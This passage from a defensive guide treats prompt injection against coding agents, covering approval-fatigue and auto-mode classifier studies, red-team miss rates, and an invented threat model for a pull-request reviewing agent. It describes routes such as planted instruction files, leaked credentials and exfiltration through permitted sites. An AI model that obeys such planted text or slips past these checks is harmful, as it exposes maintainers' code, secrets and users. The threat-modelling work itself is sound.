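Lockdown Mode doesn't stop planted text from reaching the model. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page warns that a stored web page or an uploaded file could still make an answer wrong, and that data could still leak through connected apps. It also says the setting doesn't affect Codex's network access, so a developer who turns it on in ChatGPT shouldn't assume it also protects their coding agent.

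On its help page, OpenAI tells administrators to avoid allowing writes in connected apps, even trusted ones, unless they can confirm that an attacker won't see the result. This advice is still useful for code repositories, because an attacker can read comments on a public pull request.

### Human approval and auto mode

Many agents ask the user before they run a command, but Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so users aren't necessarily careless. They seem to pay more attention to larger decisions, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

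Anthropic then tested whether people notice a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but the command never ran.

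Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode's classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Adding a human check after auto mode would have helped very little in this study. Auto mode allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 of the dangerous commands, or 89.6%.

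Anthropic paid for the study, published it and sells the product that did well in it. The testers were working on somebody else's code, so they had less to lose than a maintainer would. The study used only one dangerous command per session, so it doesn't show how often auto mode blocks legitimate work. Still, the gap is so large that these weaknesses probably don't explain all of it.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because people chose their own mode and may have used each one for different kinds of work.

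Manual approval can still be worthwhile if the agent asks rarely and the person has time to investigate. A maintainer who reads one finished change before merging it is in a better position than one who approves 50 commands while the agent prepares it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Classifiers and fixed limits

Model providers also train their models to resist planted instructions, and developers can mark untrusted text or repeat the user's request after it. In the evaluation with 720 attempts per model, most of the resistance came from the models themselves. Larger models aren't necessarily safer, however. Xu and colleagues found that within two families of open-weight models, the larger ones followed planted instructions more often.

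Classifiers such as auto mode add a second judgement. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions to find auto mode's weak points. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Some of the improvement was on attacks Anthropic had never seen, so the classifier had learned more than the examples. But Apollo designed the attacks to be difficult, and Anthropic warns that 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

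In *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), Willison wrote that he was unconvinced by AI-based protection against prompt injection because it isn't deterministic, so the same input may not always get the same decision. He wanted coding agents to run instead in a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules. By August he accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to approve everything, but he pointed out that it had missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's own study.

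The strongest reason to prefer fixed limits is that an attacker can't get around them with clever wording. If a token can't push code, nothing written in an issue will change that. A classifier has to interpret each new situation, and an attacker can keep trying until it makes a mistake. A classifier can also make matters worse. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) reports that Rehberger found a few runs in which Claude noticed it had started a hostile program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

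Fixed limits have weaknesses too. Developers can configure them badly, and the flaws Meged found in Claude Code's command checks show that even vendors make mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but "high-maintenance", because developers have to configure each new capability. When safeguards get in the way, people tend to turn them off, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

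A classifier can also make distinctions that a simple limit can't. A firewall that allows GitHub normally lets the agent reach both public and private repositories. Auto mode checks where a push is going and can block private code from going to a public one. For the calendar library, the maintainer could use fixed limits to rule out the worst results, such as an unauthorised release, and add a classifier to catch some of the mistakes those limits allow.

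## A worked threat model for a pull request reviewer

The example in this section is invented. The calendar library now has three maintainers, Ines, Joon and Petra, and receives about 500 pull requests a year from outsiders. The maintainers want an agent to comment on each one automatically. They spend an afternoon writing a threat model and later revise it twice because the facts change.

### Choosing a format

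The maintainers start by looking for a published threat model to copy. Apache Magpie (2026), a framework that open-source maintainers use to triage and review pull requests with an agent, has a detailed one. It lists each input with who controls it, and each risk the project accepts with an event that would force the project to re-evaluate it. It also labels claims by origin, so readers can tell a maintainer's confirmed answer from a guess. Nobody may close a security report based on a guess.

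Magpie's agents run on a maintainer's computer and wait for confirmation before they change anything. The calendar library's agent will run unattended, so the library's maintainers can reuse the format of Magpie's threat model but not its conclusions.

The format is also far too long for three volunteers. Extra CODEOWNERS's *Threat model* covers a service that helps decide whether a pull request may merge. Its main table is simpler, with columns for the threat, the control and the remaining risk, and it describes the last column as "part of the security contract". GitLab's *Threat Modeling HowTo* recommends giving each follow-up task a responsible person and a due date. The maintainers use Extra CODEOWNERS's three columns and add the name of whoever accepts the remaining risk.

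### Version one: the agent comments on each change

The maintainers want to protect the code that users install, the credentials for publishing it, their own judgement about what to merge, and the money they spend on the model. They list who can write the text the agent reads. Outsiders can write everything in a pull request and comment on it. The maintainers control the main branch, though it contains code by outsiders and depends on other developers' packages.

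Next, Ines checks what the draft job can do. She gave its token permission to write to pull requests so the job could post comments. According to Extra CODEOWNERS's developers, this permission also lets an app change labels and submit reviews. The runner holds that token and the key for the model, and it shares a cache of downloaded packages with the job that publishes releases. The agent can also run shell commands.

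The maintainers mark a trust boundary where strangers' text enters the prompt and another where the model's output becomes a comment. They put a third between the review job and the release job, because the two jobs share a cache. The fourth, between the agent's comment and a maintainer's decision to merge, would be easy to leave out because no software enforces it.

Prompt injection is in scope because strangers write most of what the model reads, its comments become public before anyone checks them, and a leaked credential or a faulty release would matter. The maintainers don't estimate how often an attack would succeed, because even with a perfect score in a vendor's test, the risk over 500 pull requests could be low or high.

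| Entry | Worst result without safeguards | Safeguard | Remaining risk | Accepted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | The agent publishes a credential in a comment | The agent runs without credentials, and a separate job posts its comments | The agent can publish anything it can read, but all of that is already public | Ines |
| Instructions | A stranger's AGENTS.md controls the review of the stranger's own change | The harness loads guidance from the main branch and keeps instruction files from the pull request away from the agent | The agent's vendor may add a type of instruction file that the rule misses | Ines |
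| Verdict | A favourable review leads a maintainer to merge a serious flaw | A maintainer reads every change in full, and the agent may list problems but never call a change safe | A tired maintainer may treat a short list of problems as a good sign | All three |
| Release | A misled agent tampers with cached files that the release job uses | Neither job uses the shared cache | The jobs may share something else that nobody has noticed | Joon |
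| Bill | Very long pull requests run up the cost of the model | A limit on runs per hour and a monthly spending cap | Honest contributors get no review once the cap is reached | Petra |

The maintainers build the job on GitHub Agentic Workflows, which already keeps credentials away from the agent and posts comments through a separate job. They have to loosen two defaults, one that stops workflows from running on pull requests from forks and one that hides text by less trusted authors from the agent. According to GitHub's *Example* for public repositories, the default trust level admits owners, members, collaborators and some recognised bots, so the agent would never see most outsiders' work. GitHub suggests a lower level for agents that only sort and comment. The maintainers choose one and record both changes, because anyone who later gives the agent more permissions will need to know about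 them.

They also follow the advice in GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* to let the agent submit only comment reviews, so it cannot approve or block a change.

Isbarov and colleagues measured a cost of $1.11 for a very long hostile pull request, so a monthly spending cap of $50 would cover about 45 of them.

The safeguard for the Verdict entry takes the most time. If a maintainer needs 15 minutes to read each change, 500 changes a year take 125 hours. The agent can save some of that time, because contributors can fix the problems it finds before a maintainer starts reading. But maintainers still have to read the changes in which it finds no problems.

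Before adopting the document, they test it against real events. Apache Magpie did this with about 40 of its own past issues, pull requests and scanner alerts. Three claims in its draft would have led someone to dismiss problems that the project had fixed, so the maintainers narrowed those claims. The calendar library has no such history, so Joon uses published cases. Cline's unauthorised release prompted the Release entry, which the first draft had left out because the review job's token can't publish anything.

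Another gap is that a commenter could imitate the calendar library's agent with a fake bot message like the one in the AI Security Institute's test. The maintainers add a line to the Verdict entry telling readers to check which account posted a comment.

### Version two: pushing fixes and approving updates

Six months later, the maintainers want the agent to do more. About 100 of the 500 pull requests need a small fix, such as adding a missing test, which takes a maintainer 15 minutes. A bot also proposes 90 dependency updates a year, and each takes ten minutes to check. Together these jobs take 40 hours a year. Joon suggests letting the agent push the fixes and approve the updates.

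This is a realistic request. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a setting that lets Copilot submit approvals that count towards a repository's merge rules. The setting is off by default, administrators can limit it to certain files, and a new commit cancels the approval.

The Bill entry stays the same, and so does the Leak entry, as long as a separate job still holds the token that can push. The maintainers redo the other three entries and add one.

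| Entry | What changes | Does the old safeguard suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The agent's opinion becomes the one approval that the merge rules require | No, because the point of the request is that no maintainer has to read the change |
| Release | An update approved by the agent can put an outsider's code into the next release | No, because separating the two jobs doesn't stop bad code that arrives through the main branch |
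| Instructions | The agent may write or approve files that later runs load as guidance | Only if the agent can neither change nor approve those files |
| Pushed code (new) | Code influenced by a stranger appears on one of the project's own branches, where jobs may receive secrets | There is no old safeguard, because the agent couldn't push before |

Even a routine dependency update changes the file that lists the library's packages, and GitHub puts such files on a protected list. The list also includes workflow files, agent instruction files and the file that names who must approve what. By default, Agentic Workflows blocks any change an agent makes to these files. The maintainers would have to relax this rule to let the agent prepare dependency updates itself. They can keep the rule if the bot prepares the updates, but it restricts only what the agent writes, so it wouldn't stop the agent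 from approving a bad update that somebody else had prepared.

Extra CODEOWNERS lets trusted apps approve some changes on behalf of a file's owners, but by default no app's approval can replace a person's for changes to workflows or to the files that set who may approve. Its developers warn that the default list of exceptions can't cover everything that influences an app, so each project has to add its own scripts, prompts and settings.

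Limiting the agent to documentation would reduce the risk but not remove it. GitHub also protects README.md and similar files, because agents often read them for context. In the calendar library, the best folder to limit it to is probably the one containing translated month names, where the worst result would be an embarrassing mistake.

GitHub recommends that agents that change code read only text from trusted authors or text that maintainers have already merged. Most of the small fixes are for strangers' pull requests, which this rule would hide from the agent. An optional GitHub feature lets a maintainer mark an outsider's text as trusted with a thumbs-up, but to do that responsibly, the maintainer would have to read the pull request first, which is the work Joon hoped to avoid.

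Petra proposes an alternative that keeps the agent's permissions as they are. GitHub's own reviewer can attach suggested changes to its comments, which a person can apply in a few clicks. The calendar library's agent could do the same for small fixes. For dependency updates, it could give an opinion that doesn't count as an approval, as GitHub's reviewer does by default. A maintainer would then check and approve the update.

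The maintainers estimate that a suggested fix would take three minutes to check and an update four:

| Task | Now | With suggestions and opinions | With pushing and approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 small fixes | 25 hours | 5 hours | 0 hours |
| 90 dependency updates | 15 hours | 6 hours | 0 hours |
| Total per year | 40 hours | 11 hours | 0 hours |

Petra's alternative saves 29 of the 40 hours. Joon's version would save 11 more, which is less than four hours a year for each maintainer, and only if nobody ever has to clean up after a bad change. The maintainers choose Petra's. A project with thousands of updates might have a good reason to decide otherwise, but it should make the same comparison.

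The alternative still changes the Verdict entry, because the agent may now say that an update looks sound, and the release notes it reads could have misled it. People may also click through suggestions without thinking, as most of the testers in Anthropic's study did with dangerous commands. The maintainers therefore limit suggestions to ten lines and exclude every file on GitHub's protected list. Joon accepts the remaining risk. The document records his original request and why they declined it, so future maintainers don't have to repeat the discussion.

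Apache Magpie has a similar rule. Its developers deliberately left out automatic merging, and they warn that a maintainer who approves an agent's work without reading it has in effect enabled automatic merging.

### Version three: a private repository with five contributors

Later, a company hires all three maintainers and makes the repository private, so only they and two colleagues can read it or contribute. Prompt injection still belongs in the threat model, even though everyone with access is known and trusted.

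Much of the document no longer applies. Strangers can no longer open pull requests, comment on them or submit an instruction file, so they can't run up the bill. The maintainers keep the spending cap to guard against accidents. They also keep loading guidance from the main branch, because the rule is already in place and a colleague's own agent could copy bad text into an instruction file.

However, outsiders' words still reach the model. Customers email bug reports, and colleagues paste them into issues and pull requests. The agent may also read the code and release notes of other people's packages that the library depends on. GitHub's trust levels don't help here because they are based on the account that posted the text, so a bug report pasted by a colleague gets the colleague's trust level. Apache Magpie treats issues and pull requests as "Untrusted, even on a private tracker" for a similar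 reason.

The Leak entry becomes more serious because the code is now confidential and the bug reports may contain customers' data. In the public version, everything the agent could read was public once the maintainers had removed the credentials. A comment is a less useful way to steal this information, since only five people can read it. Network access matters more than before, and a list of permitted websites gives only partial protection. Magpie's developers note that an attacker can also send data out through a permitted site such as GitHub.

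The maintainers make three changes:

- The agent loses web access and can reach GitHub only through a separate program that is limited to this repository.
- The agent no longer receives bug reports. It can still review the code, but it can't check whether a change fixes the problem that the customer described.
- For dependency updates, it receives the package's name and version numbers but not the release notes or code. Its opinion on updates becomes much less useful, so a maintainer has to check them more carefully.

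A team that used GitHub's own reviewer would have to look for less obvious ways for untrusted text to reach the prompt. According to GitHub's documentation, the reviewer can use connected tools by default, and is more likely to do so when a pull request's description mentions something they can look up, such as a ticket number. A colleague who wrote only a ticket number could therefore bring a customer's whole message into the prompt.

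After these changes, the Verdict entry lists two remaining risks. A customer's text could still reach the agent if a colleague pasted it into a code comment or a pull request's description, and someone could take over a colleague's account. The worst likely result is a bad review that a maintainer has to catch, and Petra accepts this risk. Prompt injection stays in the document, but it is no longer the project's leading threat.

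The Release entry doesn't get any shorter. Customers still install the library, and an attack through a dependency doesn't need the agent at all.

### When to reopen the document

A threat model can become wrong without anyone at the project changing a file, because the vendor can change the agent. GitHub made several such changes in 2026. In March, it let administrators skip the human approval previously required before workflows ran on its coding agent's work (GitHub, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). In June, it made its reviewer automatically read a repository's existing AGENTS.md file (GitHub, 2026).

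In July, GitHub (2026) made a more serious change. It added CLAUDE.md, GEMINI.md and REVIEW.md to the files the reviewer reads, and began taking instructions from the branch under review instead of the branch it would merge into. This lets maintainers test new instructions before merging them, but it also resembles the instruction-file route from GitInject. A project that uses this reviewer should test from an outside account whether the change applies to pull requests from forks. If it does, an entry like the calendar library's Instructions entry would no longer be accurate.

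The maintainers agree to reopen the document after any of these events:

| Event | What to check again |
|---|---|
| The agent gets a new tool | What the tool can read or change, who could have written its results, and whether it can send data out |
| The harness supports a new kind of instruction file | Whether the harness loads that file from an unmerged change |
| The token gets wider permissions | The worst result in every entry, as in version two |
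| The job gets a new trigger | Who can now start the agent, and which secrets the job receives |
| The vendor or the team changes the model | Whether the agent still handles a fixed set of harmless test pull requests correctly |

Test results need the most careful reading after a change of model, since newer models tested in GitInject did not always resist hostile instruction files. A bad result on the test pull requests is a good reason to pause the agent. The tests cover only a few known attacks, so a good result is weak evidence and the maintainers won't expand the token's permissions because of it. Safeguards that don't rely on the model, such as keeping credentials away from it, don't need retesting when the model changes.

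The maintainers also need a way to notice these events. Ines pins the version of each component where she can, so an update arrives as a pull request that somebody has to read. Hosted services can still change without a pull request, so Petra agrees to read the vendors' release notes every three months.

They keep this commitment small because a short task with a name and a date is more likely to happen. Apache Magpie promises a structured attack exercise every quarter, but according to its list of accepted gaps, nobody has scheduled one yet.

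Finally, the maintainers give each accepted risk an expiry date of one year. When someone turns off the built-in protections in Extra CODEOWNERS, its developers similarly ask for a record of who owns the exception, why it was made, what protects the project instead and when it ends. If nobody renews an acceptance in time, Ines switches off the part of the agent that depends on it.
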